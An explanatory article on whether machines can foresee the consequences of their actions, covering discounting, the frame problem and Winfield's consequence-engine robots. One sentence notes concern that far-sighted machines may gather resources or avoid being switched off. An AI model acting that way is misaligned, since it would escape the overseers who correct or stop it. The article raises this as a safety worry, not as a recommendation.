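# Whether robots can reason about the consequences of their own actions

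## What it means for a machine to foresee the results of its actions

Machine foresight is a machine's ability to predict the results of an action before taking it and to use that prediction in choosing what to do. The machine may be a robot with a body or a software agent, which is a program that works towards a goal by taking actions on a computer, such as running commands or sending messages. A thermostat has no foresight because it turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, without representing what the temperature will be in an hour. A chess program has a great deal of foresight, but only about chess. Since the 1940s researchers have disagreed about how much more machines can foresee, and about whether machines that look far ahead are safer for people than machines that do not.

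### Purpose, feedback and prediction

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), a short essay that helped found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The essay proposed classifying an object's behaviour by its inputs and outputs alone, whatever its inner structure, so that one scheme could cover both cats and torpedoes.

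The scheme starts with active behaviour, in which the object itself supplies the energy, and narrows it in stages. Active behaviour is purposeful when an observer can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in some definite relation to another object or event. A clock's behaviour is not purposeful, although people build clocks for a purpose, because its movement heads towards no final condition. The behaviour of a torpedo that homes in on its target is purposeful. The torpedo also uses negative feedback, meaning that the remaining gap between its position and the goal governs what it does next. A frog strikes at a fly too fast for any such correction on the way. Feedback can also go wrong. A machine that steers towards a moving light and overshoots may overcorrect, overshoot further on the other side and eventually miss the light altogether.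 Rosenblueth and colleagues likened this to cerebellar disease, in which a patient's hand swings more and more widely as it brings a glass of water to the mouth.

An amoeba follows the source it reacts to without predicting anything. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is going to be, which the essay calls first-order prediction because the cat extrapolates a single path. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. Using a sling or a bow and arrow takes still higher orders of prediction, presumably because the user must also foresee how the weapon will behave.

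The cat predicts what something else will do, while the stone-thrower predicts a result of their own act before performing it. Foresight in the sense defined above begins with this step, which deserves more attention than it got in 1943.

Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that sense organs and internal organization limit the order of prediction an animal or machine can reach. A bloodhound on a trail senses only the strength of a smell, which is too little to extrapolate from, while eyes locate things well enough to support prediction. A machine meant to intercept a moving light needs both a photoelectric cell and a structure that can interpret the cell's signals. They thought the nervous system of a rat or a dog probably rules out predictions of the third or fourth order, and that humans may be capable of quite high-order ones. They knew of no difference in kind that would prevent machines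 from reaching higher orders.

Their measure is incomplete, though, because the order of a prediction is only the number of paths it combines. It doesn't measure how far ahead those paths run or what else they affect. An archer can solve a high-order problem without considering the person standing behind the target.

### Models inside the machine

A classification based only on what can be observed from outside also leaves open what does the predicting. Craik (1943) offered an answer the same year in *The Nature of Explanation*. He described prediction as three steps: a person translates an external process into words, numbers or other symbols, reasons from these to further symbols, and translates the result back into external events. An engineer can thus find out whether a bridge will bear a train without building the bridge. Craik, a psychologist, thought machines could do this too. Kelvin's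 tide predictor, an arrangement of pulleys on levers, looks nothing like the sea, but it combines oscillations as the tide does and so traces the water level in advance. Craik also cited the anti-aircraft predictors of the time.

Craik hypothesized that brains do the same. An organism that carries "a 'small-scale model' of external reality and of its own possible actions" can try out alternatives, pick the best, and react to a situation before it arises. He also cautioned that a working model is a kind of analogy, and must break down somewhere because it differs from the thing it imitates. This is still true of every simulator.

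The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen later turned this into a definition. In *Anticipatory Systems*, which he drafted in 1979 and published in 1985, Rosen (2012) called a system anticipatory if it contains a predictive model of itself, its environment, or both, and uses the predictions to control what it does now. The behaviour of a reactive system, by contrast, depends only on the past and present. Rosen argued that anticipation does not require the future to cause anything in the present, because the model and its prediction already exist and they cause the behaviour. *Robert Rosen's anticipatory systems*, an exposition of the theory, likewise concludes that causality remains intact.

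An anticipatory system therefore acts on its prediction even when the prediction is false. In her preface to the second edition of her father's book, Judith Rosen gives the example of garden "annuals", many of which are perennials from places without a hard winter. Native plants in western New York start to go dormant in August. The imported ones keep blooming until the first freeze kills them, because nothing in their inherited make-up corresponds to such a winter.

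Rosen probably would not have counted a robot as anticipatory. In *On Information and Complexity*, Rosen (1985) held that anticipatory control distinguishes living things, and that only a system that is complex in his technical sense can have it, meaning that no single set of states and laws describes the system fully. But the definition in his book does not mention living matter, and a robot that consults a simulator before it moves satisfies the definition as worded. Later arguments about machines depend only on that definition.

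### The parts of a predicting machine

The *state* of a household robot mopping a kitchen floor is the situation at one moment, including the robot's own condition. It covers where the bucket stands, which tiles are wet and how much charge the battery holds. An *action* is something the robot can do next. A *world model*, *f*, is any part of the robot that predicts the next state, *f*(*s*, *a*), from the present state *s* and a candidate action *a*. The robot can feed each prediction back into the model with a further action, producing a sequence of predicted states called a *rollout*. In the simplest arrangement, the robot makes one rollout for each candidate plan, scores the rollouts, carries out the first action of the best plan, then repeats the process from the state it actually reaches.

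A robot can also behave sensibly without predicting the results of its actions at the moment it acts. If training has penalized it often enough for knocking over buckets, it may steer around them out of something like habit. An observer using the 1943 approach could hardly tell this robot from one that predicts. The difference appears when the robots meet something new, such as a glass vase in place of the bucket. A robot whose model covers glass can predict what would happen to the vase, even if it has never been penalized in that situation.

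### Five abilities under one word

The word "foresight" is used for at least five abilities, and people who disagree about it sometimes have different ones in mind. The mopping robot can lack any one of them and still have the others.

If a robot's model treats a full bucket as no heavier than an empty one, the robot might tip the bucket while nudging it aside and spill water across the floor. This is a failure to predict an outcome, and it can happen even if the robot has planned the whole morning, allowed for everyone in the house and given great weight to any harm.

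Predicting far ahead is a separate matter. A robot whose rollouts stop after ten seconds can predict every stroke of the mop to the centimetre and still use up its clean water on the first half of the floor. Its model was good enough to reveal the problem, had the robot run it for longer. (Accuracy and distance are not wholly independent, since each step of a rollout starts from the last prediction and inherits its errors.)

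Other consequences happen soon but lie outside the task. Wet tiles are slippery, and in a minute the resident will come in for coffee. If the robot's states include tiles, dirt and water but no people, no rollout, however long, will include a fall. An effect not mentioned in the assigned goal is an *off-task consequence*, or side effect. Most of these many effects are unimportant, and the difficulty of finding the ones that matter without checking all the others is part of what logicians and philosophers call the frame problem.

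A model might also cover the tiles, the water and the resident but leave out the robot, whose dirty wheels will leave tracks on the floor it has just cleaned. To include itself in the prediction, the robot must represent its own body and also predict its own later behaviour. Even with an accurate forecast of the kitchen, it may leave a puddle by the door because it expects to come back and dry it, without foreseeing that its low battery will send it to the charger first.

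A correct prediction may have no effect on what a robot does. If the resident slips in every rollout in which the robot mops the doorway at eight o'clock, but the rollouts are scored only on clean tiles per minute, the robot will still mop the doorway at eight. Better sensors or a faster simulator would not help, because the designers gave the predicted slip no weight in the choice. Rosen's definition covers this case by requiring that a system use its predictions to control what it does. When a machine takes a harmful action in an experiment, the action alone does not show whether the machine failed to predict the harm or predicted it and gave it no weight.

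### Horizons and discount factors

How far ahead a consequence still affects a system's choice, counted in steps, is the system's *planning horizon*. Designers limit it in two ways.

A planner can simply cut its rollouts off after a fixed number of steps. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) defines such a planning window, in which a planner considers sequences of *W* actions and ignores any reward after them. Stopping early reduces computation. With *A* possible actions at each step, there are *A* to the power *W* sequences, so a robot with ten actions has 100,000 sequences at five steps and ten billion at ten.

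The other way is to let later consequences fade. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards, the system acts so as to make a total as large as possible. That total, the return, usually has the form

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

where R₁ is the reward at the next step and γ (gamma), the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward by γ once more. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and at γ = 1 all rewards count alike. A harm enters the sum as a negative reward.

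A harm 50 steps ahead therefore keeps γ⁵⁰ of its weight, which is 0.5% at a discount factor of 0.9 and about 60% at 0.99. If a shortcut earns the robot one point now and causes damage 50 steps later, the damage has to exceed 194 points to outweigh the gain at 0.9, while 1.7 points is enough at 0.99.

The usual summary figure is the *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and 100 steps when γ is 0.99. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains the formula by showing that a reward of 1 at every step, forever, adds up to 10 when γ is 0.9, the same total as ten steps without discounting. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) gives a more physical reading, in which 1 − γ is the chance that the process ends at any given step, as when a robot breaks down. A robot with a 10% chance of breaking down at each step lasts ten steps on average.

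Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count, however. With a discount factor of 0.9, about 35% of the total weight lies beyond the tenth step. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a stricter measure, the number of steps that hold all but a chosen fraction of the weight. If that fraction is 1%, the horizon is 44 steps at 0.9 and 459 at 0.99. The length of a step can also vary. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a textbook, separates the discount factor, which is part of the objective, from the physical interval between samples. For a robot that picks a new action ten times a second, 100 steps last ten seconds. If each step is a whole chore, they may last weeks.

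Designers often choose a low discount factor (γ) for reasons other than indifference to the future. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, tends to perform more stably with a lower γ, even when the objective itself contains no discounting. *POMRL* (2022) finds that when planners must estimate their world model from data, the best horizon grows as they get more data. With little data, a long rollout mostly accumulates errors. But a short horizon makes some tasks unsolvable. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* points out that for every effective horizon, there is a task that needs a longer one.

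According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all frameworks for training language models with reinforcement learning set γ to 1, and in many set-ups the model receives a single reward at the end of the episode, for instance for a correct answer. Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*, describe the same practice and note that much of the existing theory doesn't apply to it, because that theory assumes a γ below 1. With γ at 1, a reward counts the same whenever it arrives in the episode, but whatever happens after the episode ends has no weight. Anything the reward leaves out also has no weight, so if the resident's fall has a reward of zero, it doesn't count at any discount factor.

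Looking further ahead can lead a machine into later harm or away from it. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small example in which a system chooses between two branches. The left branch gives a reward of 10 at once. The right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50, so its discounted value is 50γ − 50γ², where the discount factor γ is higher for a more far-sighted system. This value exceeds 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72, so only a system in that range takes the right branch and incurs the loss. A more short-sighted system takes the left branch because it gives the later 50 too little weight, and a more far-sighted one does so because the loss cancels most of the gain.

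### What the positions disagree about

Writers on machine foresight disagree about two questions. The first is how far machines can foresee the results of their actions. Some hold that a machine cannot tell which consequences matter, others that engineers can build foresight in with a simulator, and others that language models lack foresight and that learned world models would supply it. The second question is whether short foresight makes a machine safer. Some see danger in a machine that cannot foresee effects beyond its task, and Wiener warned in 1960 that a machine may pursue a badly chosen purpose too fast for people to stop it. Others worry more about long-range planning, which may give a machine reason to gather resources or avoid being switched off. They consider a *myopic* machine safer, meaning one whose choices depend only on immediate or very near results.

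## The case that machines cannot tell which consequences matter

The most pessimistic view of machine foresight holds that every action has endlessly many consequences, that only a handful of them matter, and that which ones matter depends on the situation in ways no programmer can write down beforehand. On this view, even a fast machine with all the information it needed could miss the one result that ruins its plan. The argument grew out of the original frame problem, a bookkeeping difficulty in logic. Logicians have more or less solved that difficulty, but some philosophers think the solution doesn't address the hard part, which is working out which consequences matter.

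### What an action leaves unchanged

In the 1960s many AI researchers hoped to give a robot its knowledge as sentences in formal logic, from which it would deduce what each action leads to. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes worked out such a scheme in 1969. They wanted to prove that a person who looks up a number in the telephone book and then dials it will get into conversation with the other party. The proof failed because their axioms did not rule out the person losing the telephone while looking up the number. They had to add the assumption that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

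*The Frame Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a simpler example with two rules. Painting an object a colour gives it that colour, and moving an object to a place puts it there. A robot paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. The two rules imply that the object is now in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because they leave open whether moving an object changes its colour. The designer has to add that moving an object does not change its colour and that painting it does not change its position.

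McCarthy and Hayes called a statement that an action leaves a property unchanged a frame axiom. Most actions leave most properties unchanged, so *M* actions and *N* properties require almost *M* × *N* frame axioms. A household robot that can perform 50 actions and tracks 200 properties would need nearly 10,000, most of them as obvious as "opening the fridge does not move the sofa".

It would be much easier to state one rule that nothing changes unless there is evidence that it does. Classical logic cannot express this rule, because a new premise in classical logic never cancels an old conclusion, and the rule must allow for exceptions, such as when the robot moves the object into a pot of paint. During the 1980s researchers developed logics in which a new fact can overturn a conclusion, but some of these produced odd results even in very simple stories.

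### Reiter's solution and what it assumes

The computer scientist Ray Reiter found a way in 1991 to stay within ordinary logic. His designer does not go through the actions listing what each one leaves alone, but goes through the properties and writes down, for each one, everything that can change it. AIMA's *Exercise 10.16*, which accompanies the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, contains an example from a game in which an agent carries an arrow:

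HaveArrow(t+1) ⇔ HaveArrow(t) ∧ ¬Shoot(t)

The agent has the arrow at the next moment exactly if it has the arrow now and does not shoot. This one line also covers walking, turning and every other action in the game, without mentioning them. Logicians call it a successor-state axiom. In general, a property holds after an action if the action brings it about, or if the property held before and the action does not end it. For the painted object, this gives:

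Colour(x, c) holds after action a ⇔ a paints x with c, or Colour(x, c) held before and a does not paint x another colour

One axiom per property is enough, so the household robot needs 200 where it needed nearly 10,000.

The saving depends on the designer having listed every possible cause of change. If the designer leaves out dipping in paint, the robot will validly infer that a red object lowered into blue paint stays red. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in lecture slides on knowledge representation, note that the basic scheme also cannot represent hidden events that the agent did not cause, simultaneous actions, or continuous movement such as pushing an object from one spot to another.

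Programs also have trouble with the indirect effects of actions. In *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)*, McIlraith (1997) used the example of a power plant's water supply. One rule is that water enters a pipe if the pump is on and both the pump and its power supply are working. When an operator turns on the pump, anyone who knows machinery expects the water to flow. A program that assumes as little change as possible rates that outcome no higher than two others, in which the power supply or the pump has broken.

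McIlraith gets the program to pick it too by reading each rule only from cause to effect, as its author wrote it. Her procedure then turns the rules into Reiter-style axioms. It works for a restricted class of rules, roughly those in which effects never loop back to their causes. But the knowledge that a pump is more likely to pump than to break comes from the person who wrote the rules. *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem*, which develops a related method, describes a similar likely limit of such methods, which is that there may be no uniform way to decide which properties an agent can affect in a given domain.

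### Three robots and a bomb

The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the wider problem famous with a story in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984). A robot called R1 learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. It finds the key, sees that the battery is on a wagon, and pulls the wagon out before the bomb goes off. R1 knew that the bomb was on the wagon too, but had not worked out that pulling the wagon out would also bring out the bomb.

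The designers build a second robot, R1D1, which deduces the side effects of a plan before acting on it. R1D1 proves that pulling the wagon out will not change the colour of the walls, and is proving that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels when the bomb explodes. The designers then build R2D1, which sorts implications into relevant and irrelevant ones and ignores the irrelevant ones. When they shout at R2D1 to do something, it is sitting outside the room and replies that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications. It says it puts each one on a list as soon as it finds it irrelevant, and the bomb goes off before it acts.

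R1 has both of the facts it needs but fails to combine them, because it assumes that an action changes only what the action's definition mentions. Planning programs of the early 1970s were built on the same assumption. Dennett objects that nobody ever does just one thing, since whoever carries a plate to the table also carries the turkey on it. A successor-state axiom for the bomb's position would correct R1's error, but only if somebody had considered that things on a wagon move with it.

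R1D1 reasons without mistakes, but any action has endless true consequences, and the fact that a consequence is true doesn't show whether to work it out first. With a faster processor, R1D1 could prove more about walls and wheels, but it would still reach the consequence involving the bomb only by luck.

R2D1 has to examine an implication before it can label it, so the sorting takes as much work as the deduction it was supposed to save. Dennett cites the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky on why adding axioms does not help. Each new axiom in a logical system permits more conclusions without ruling any out, so a robot given axioms about relevance can still derive all the unwanted theorems, along with statements that they are irrelevant. The robot needs to ignore things without considering them first.

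Better forecasts would not solve this problem either. Dennett imagines that R1D1 knows the exact probability of every effect of its action: 0.7864 that the wheels will make an audible noise, 0.5 that the door will open inwards, and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. The robot would still have to recognize that the probability about the bomb is the one that matters, and without a way to do that it would lose its battery.

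R1D1 could instead reason backwards, a remedy the story passes over. It would start from its goal of keeping the battery intact and check what might destroy it, which would lead it to the bomb fairly soon. This is an improvement, but the list of things that can destroy a battery is open-ended. Reasoning backwards also does not help with off-task consequences, because a robot that checks only for threats to its battery has no reason to notice a person standing in the doorway.

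Dennett's story is a thought experiment, so it proves nothing about machines in general. SHAKEY, a real robot of the period at the research institute SRI, managed with an exhaustive set of frame axioms because its surroundings were so simple. Dennett gives good reason to think that three natural designs for a deductive planner would fail in more complex surroundings, but he leaves open whether another design would succeed.

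### Dreyfus and Fodor on relevance

Two decades earlier, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI, had argued that no design of this general type could succeed. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) used the example of betting on horses. A horse's age, jockey and past performance are usually enough to go on, and he allowed that a machine restricted to these might do better than the average handicapper. But occasionally the race depends on the horse's allergy to goldenrod, or on a fight the jockey has just had with the owner. A machine that examined every such possibility would never finish calculating, and one that left them out would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person, who keeps them at the edge of awareness.

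Dreyfus argued that adding a program to select the relevant facts does not help, because that program needs some way to tell the essential from the inessential, and so requires yet another program above it. *Cognition in Context* (Wheeler 2008) quotes a visual example he gave later. To pick out two dots in a picture as eyes, a program must already have recognized a face. To recognize the face, it must separate features such as hair from shadows, which requires knowing the wider setting, for instance that the picture shows a home, where one expects faces. But it can recognize the home only by the home's own relevant features, and so on without end.

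Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, asked the same kind of question about a robot's beliefs. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's illustration, a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard and updates its record of where the cup is. Most programs would leave all other records alone, but if a spoon was resting in the cup, the record of the spoon's position is now false. Fodor wanted to know how the robot could ever be sure it had checked enough, which he described as an engineer's view of "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". He thought no fact could be ruled out in advance, because any fact might turn out to bear on any other.

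Fast lookup is useful only once a machine has worked out what to look up, so search engines do not refute him. They find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but a machine must first work out that those are the two things to search for.

Fodor also attacked the premise that most things stay the same when somebody acts. He defined a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is on, so flipping the switch changes every particle in the universe. No sensible designer would have a robot keep track of fridgeons, but the designer leaves them out by judging which properties are worth including, and logic does not supply that judgment.

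McCarthy (1985) was less alarmed. In *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels*, he agreed with most of Dennett's paper but complained that the definition of the frame problem was unclear. He wanted to keep the name for the narrow problem, which he thought the newer logics had essentially solved. For the wider problem of expressing what follows from actions and events, he preferred "prediction problem", a term he took from the AI researcher Drew McDermott.

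McCarthy wrote that no general program existed that could reason from a store of facts to what it should do, and that the difficulties of building one were poorly understood. Existing programs worked because people had debugged the particular collection of facts inside them. A program that drew only true conclusions might start drawing false ones when someone added more true facts.

McCarthy thus considered the problem unfinished research, while Dreyfus and Fodor considered it a barrier. They disagree over the regress argument's premise that a machine can judge relevance only by applying a rule, which it must first identify as the relevant one. If the premise is true, the regress has no end, but it never starts if a machine can be built so that the relevant facts simply have more effect on what it does.

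### The growth of search

Even if a robot had a complete list of the relevant facts, it would need to choose a plan. With 30 possible actions at each of 10 steps, there are 30¹⁰, or about 6 × 10¹⁴, possible sequences. A computer that evaluates a billion sequences a second would need almost a week to go through them all, or about 17 years if there were 12 steps.

Dreyfus argued that this growth forced the chess programs of his day to discard most lines of play unexamined. They would sometimes discard the winning one, so there would always be games that people could win and machines could not. Results at the time supported him, as a program by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. Chess programs have since overtaken every human player, with faster hardware and better ways to decide which lines to drop. Dreyfus had called this objection merely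 practical in the case of chess, where a fixed set of concepts determines every possible position. He based his objection in principle on cases like the horse race.

In the early 1990s, the computer scientist Tom Bylander proved that propositional planning is PSPACE-complete. In propositional planning, a state is a list of facts, each true or false, and every action has conditions and effects drawn from that list. The problem is to determine whether any sequence of actions leads from the starting state to the goal. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, however long the solution takes. "Complete" means that planning is as hard as any problem in the class, so a fast method for all planning problems would yield a fast method for everything else in PSPACE. Nobody has found such a method,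 and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Planning is hard partly because *n* facts allow 2ⁿ states. Fifty facts allow about 10¹⁵ states, and in the worst case even the shortest plan passes through a large share of them.

This result applies to the hardest planning problems, which probably don't include kitchen tasks. Many everyday problems can be split into parts that a planner can solve separately, and a robot that only needs an adequate plan doesn't have to search for the best one. The result also gives no reason to think that people do better, since presumably no brain has a fast method for every planning problem either.

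More importantly, Bylander's theorem is about finding a plan. Predicting the result of a given plan is easy in such a world, because the robot only has to apply the effects of each action in turn. R1 already had its plan and only needed to predict the result. The growth of search therefore limits how many futures a machine can compare, but doesn't prevent it from predicting the result of a single plan.

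### Everyone's problem

Dennett credited AI with discovering the frame problem and did not count it against the field. He thought it was everyone's problem, because anyone who takes the brain to be physical has to explain how it finds the right piece of knowledge in time. People do this imperfectly. They can plan how to get a piano upstairs, even walk through the whole operation, and still meet an obstacle they could have foreseen. Dennett suspected that people stay out of trouble less by planning well than by remembering stories of other people's blunders and checking their progress often. On this view, a machine needs "reliable but not foolproof" expectations.

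Wheeler replies that appealing to human limits doesn't help much. Ignoring most of what one knows is a good short cut only if the ignored part is mostly irrelevant. If the machine picks short cuts to suit the situation, it has to solve the relevance problem again to pick them, and if it always uses the same ones, there is no reason to expect them to leave out the right things. This is a fair objection to any particular short cut an engineer might propose, but it can't establish that the task is impossible, because people are physical systems and mostly manage it. Dreyfus conceded nearly as much in 1965. It seemed to him that a device that worked exactly like a human brain could behave intelligently, unless having a body turned out to be essential. He aimed his argument at digital computers that work through explicit data and rules.

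The roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991 to do without the explicit data. His robots repeatedly sensed their surroundings instead of keeping a detailed internal model, so they had no large store of beliefs that could go out of date. Wheeler illustrates the approach with a robot cricket by Barbara Webb. A female cricket finds a mate by his song. Her eardrum vibrates more strongly on the side nearer to the sound, and she moves towards that side. Two nerve cells between her ears and legs respond to the rhythm of the male's song, and other rhythms fail to produce the right movement. A robot that works this way never has to sort relevant sounds from irrelevant ones, because only the relevant sound steers it.

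The cricket's mechanism shows that a machine can respond to what is relevant without a rule for relevance, but nothing in the mechanism predicts what will happen if the cricket turns left. A robot built this way would rescue its battery from the bomb only if someone had wired it to respond to bombs.

Some robots of this school do look ahead a little. One that Wheeler describes steers towards a light by building a temporary map of the obstacles it has just detected and using the map to plan only its next movement.

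Wheeler distinguishes acting well within one context from coping with an open-ended range of new ones, and he relies on mechanisms like the cricket's only within one context. To cope with new contexts, he suggests systems whose parts continuously influence one another, which he presents as the beginnings of a potential solution. Dreyfus had some sympathy with Brooks's approach but judged that its early robots "finesse rather than solve the frame problem" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia).

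The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved". It describes the wider problem as still a threat to philosophers who believe that thinking consists of inferences over sentence-like representations. The wider problem is much less serious for anyone who rejects that view.

Language models fit this picture badly, because nobody supplies them with a list of facts and rules for relevance. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model predicts text well, and those numbers then determine how strongly each part of the input text affects the rest of the calculation. This is a plausible answer to the regress, since a learned weighting takes effect without a further rule to select it. Dennett complained that 1970s AI programs that relied on stereotyped situations needed a designer to repair them whenever the world departed from the stereotype. Training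 partly meets this complaint, because it corrects many errors without anyone having to write a repair for each.

Neither point shows that the learned weighting picks out the right facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions arguments that the frame problem arises in neural networks too, and any machine can have information without using it. Experiments are needed to find out how often a language model does this and, separately, whether it plans ahead. If a model spots the bomb in Dennett's story, that is weak evidence that it can pick out the right facts, because the story and its moral have been in print for decades and are probably in the training text. A better test would give an agent an ordinary task with one harmful side effect among thousands of harmless ones, and leave the harmful one out of the instructions.

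## The case that foresight can be built in with a simulator

Some roboticists treat foresight as a component that engineers can add to a robot. Such a robot contains a simulator, where it tries an action first and records where everything ends up. The robots in Dennett's bomb story instead deduced the consequences of an action from a list of facts. The simulator applies the same physics to every object, so if the simulated robot pulls a wagon with a bomb on it, the bomb moves too, without anyone having to write an axiom about things on wagons.

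### Trying out an action without taking it

The computer scientist John Holland wrote in *Complex Adaptive Systems* (1992) that an internal model allows a system "to look ahead to the future consequences of current ..." without committing itself to them. Craik had suggested much the same about brains in 1943.

*The Role of Language in Intelligence* (Dennett, 1994) places this ability in a scheme called the Tower of Generate-and-Test. Creatures on every floor generate and test candidate behaviours, but they differ in where the test happens. Darwinian creatures, on the ground floor, have behaviour that is fixed at birth, so natural selection tests the whole animal. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try out actions during their lives and repeat the ones that work, which goes well unless an early mistake kills them. Popperian creatures test actions in an inner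 environment and discard the worst before trying any for real. They are named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who said that this arrangement "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". Gregorian creatures, at the top, also use tools that their culture has designed, above all words.

An animal can manage without testing its actions internally first as long as its surroundings stay regular. Beavers hate the sound of running water and try to stop it, normally by mending their dams. When a researcher played recordings of running water through loudspeakers, the beavers plastered the loudspeakers with mud.

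Dennett argued that a Popperian creature, which tests actions in an inner environment before trying them, needs that environment to contain a lot of information about the outer one. There must also be an ordinary explanation of how the information got there. In most robots with simulators, a programmer supplied it.

Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006), in *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling*, built a four-legged robot that acquired part of this information by itself. It inferred the structure of its own body from how its sensor readings changed when it ran its motors. According to Scientific American, the robot kept a population of 15 candidate models of itself. After a movement, it compared each model's prediction with the actual tilt of its body, discarded the models that had predicted wrongly, and bred new candidates from the better ones. It then used its self-model to find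 a way to move, throwing its body forward rather like an inchworm. When Bongard severed one of its limbs, the robot repeated the procedure and hobbled forward with a gait that nobody had programmed.

The robot's model covered only its body, however, so it could not have foreseen walking into a hole. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England in Bristol, credits the next step to Richard Vaughan and Mauricio Zuluaga, who in 2006 demonstrated a robot that simulated both itself and its surroundings. In *Robots with Internal Models*, Winfield (2014) calls this perhaps the first experimental proof that a robot can use a model of itself to anticipate and avoid unsafe actions. He goes further than most in arguing that autonomous robots may never be safe without such a mechanism.

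### The consequence engine

Winfield called his version a *consequence engine*, a simulator inside the robot that tests each possible next action before the robot chooses one.

A tracking system first gives the engine the positions of the robot and everything near it, along with the speed and direction of anything that moves. The engine then sets up a matching simulated world, which includes the terrain, the other people or robots, and a model of the robot's own body, sensors and motors. The simulation also includes an exact copy of the robot's control program, so the simulated robot reacts as the real one would.

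The engine then runs the first candidate action for a fixed length of simulated time while the other moving figures continue on their way. It records where everyone ends up and whether anyone has collided or fallen, then resets the simulation to the same starting point and repeats the process for each remaining action. An evaluator gives each result separate danger scores, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), for the robot and for each of the others. A separate set of rules compares the scores according to whatever safety or ethical principle the designers have chosen. After testing every action, the engine passes a set of weights to the controller, which chooses the action.

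The engine runs alongside the controller, and the robot can work without it. In Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (2014), Winfield compares it to a governor that rules out certain actions. If a robot has a wall to its left and a hole straight ahead, the engine rules out going left or ahead, which leaves going right or standing still. Both are safe, so the engine allows both, and the controller selects going right because the robot's destination lies that way.

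Keeping the two parts separate has practical advantages. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, point out that engineers can inspect a separate checking layer, and even verify it mathematically, without analysing the whole robot.

### A person walking towards a hole

The main example comes from Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*. A robot and a person are both near a deep hole, and the person is about to walk into it. The robot has four possible next actions, which the engine might score like this:

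| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The robot avoids the hole, the person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person before she reaches the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe, the person falls in |

A robot that considered only its own safety would go left or stand still. Winfield and his co-authors therefore add a rule. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks from the actions that are safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action least dangerous for the person. Here the rule selects "ahead right", and the robot causes a minor collision to prevent a fall. By ruling out every other action, the engine in effect determines what the robot does.

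Winfield and colleagues note that the rule closely matches the first law of robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm through inaction. They don't claim that an ethicist would call the robot ethical. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield answers "not very". He also quotes the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, who thought the robot was ethical in a limited sense because it applies consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results.

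Even this small example requires a choice that no simulator can make, which is how to weigh danger to the robot against danger to the person. Under the 2014 rule, danger to the robot stops counting as soon as its actions make any difference to the person. *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (Winfield, 2025) instead describes "ahead right" as the action with the lowest combined score, 8, against 10, 20 and 10 for the others. Both rules select the same action here. But if the rescue would destroy the robot, the scores for "ahead right" would be 10 and 4, making 14. Given the same predictions, a robot that minimized the total would stand still and let the person fall, while one that followed the 2014 rule would go to the rescue.

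### The trials of 2014

Winfield and his co-authors tested the engine on e-pucks, small wheeled robots. The robot with the engine, A, had to cross a 220 by 180 centimetre arena containing a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. A second e-puck, H, stood in for the person. H could steer around obstacles but could not detect the hole.

The engine ran every half second, and its simulator was about 600 times faster than real time. Each round therefore allowed 300 seconds of simulated time, enough to simulate 30 actions for 10 seconds each. Each action was a move to a point on a grid around the hole and the destination. In 10 seconds, H would travel about 70 centimetres and A at most a metre.

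The team scored the points by giving A a pull towards its destination and a stronger pull towards any robot the simulation showed to be in danger. They report that the second pull wasn't strictly necessary but made A react much faster. The trials therefore tested A's predictions together with a built-in tendency to intervene.

In the first trial, A was alone, on a course where the pull towards its destination would have taken it into the hole. It avoided the hole every time. In the second trial, H headed for the hole. A began on its usual path, but turned and drove at H once its simulation showed H falling in. H's infrared sensors detected A, and H swerved away from the hole. A then went on to its destination. A rescued H in every run.

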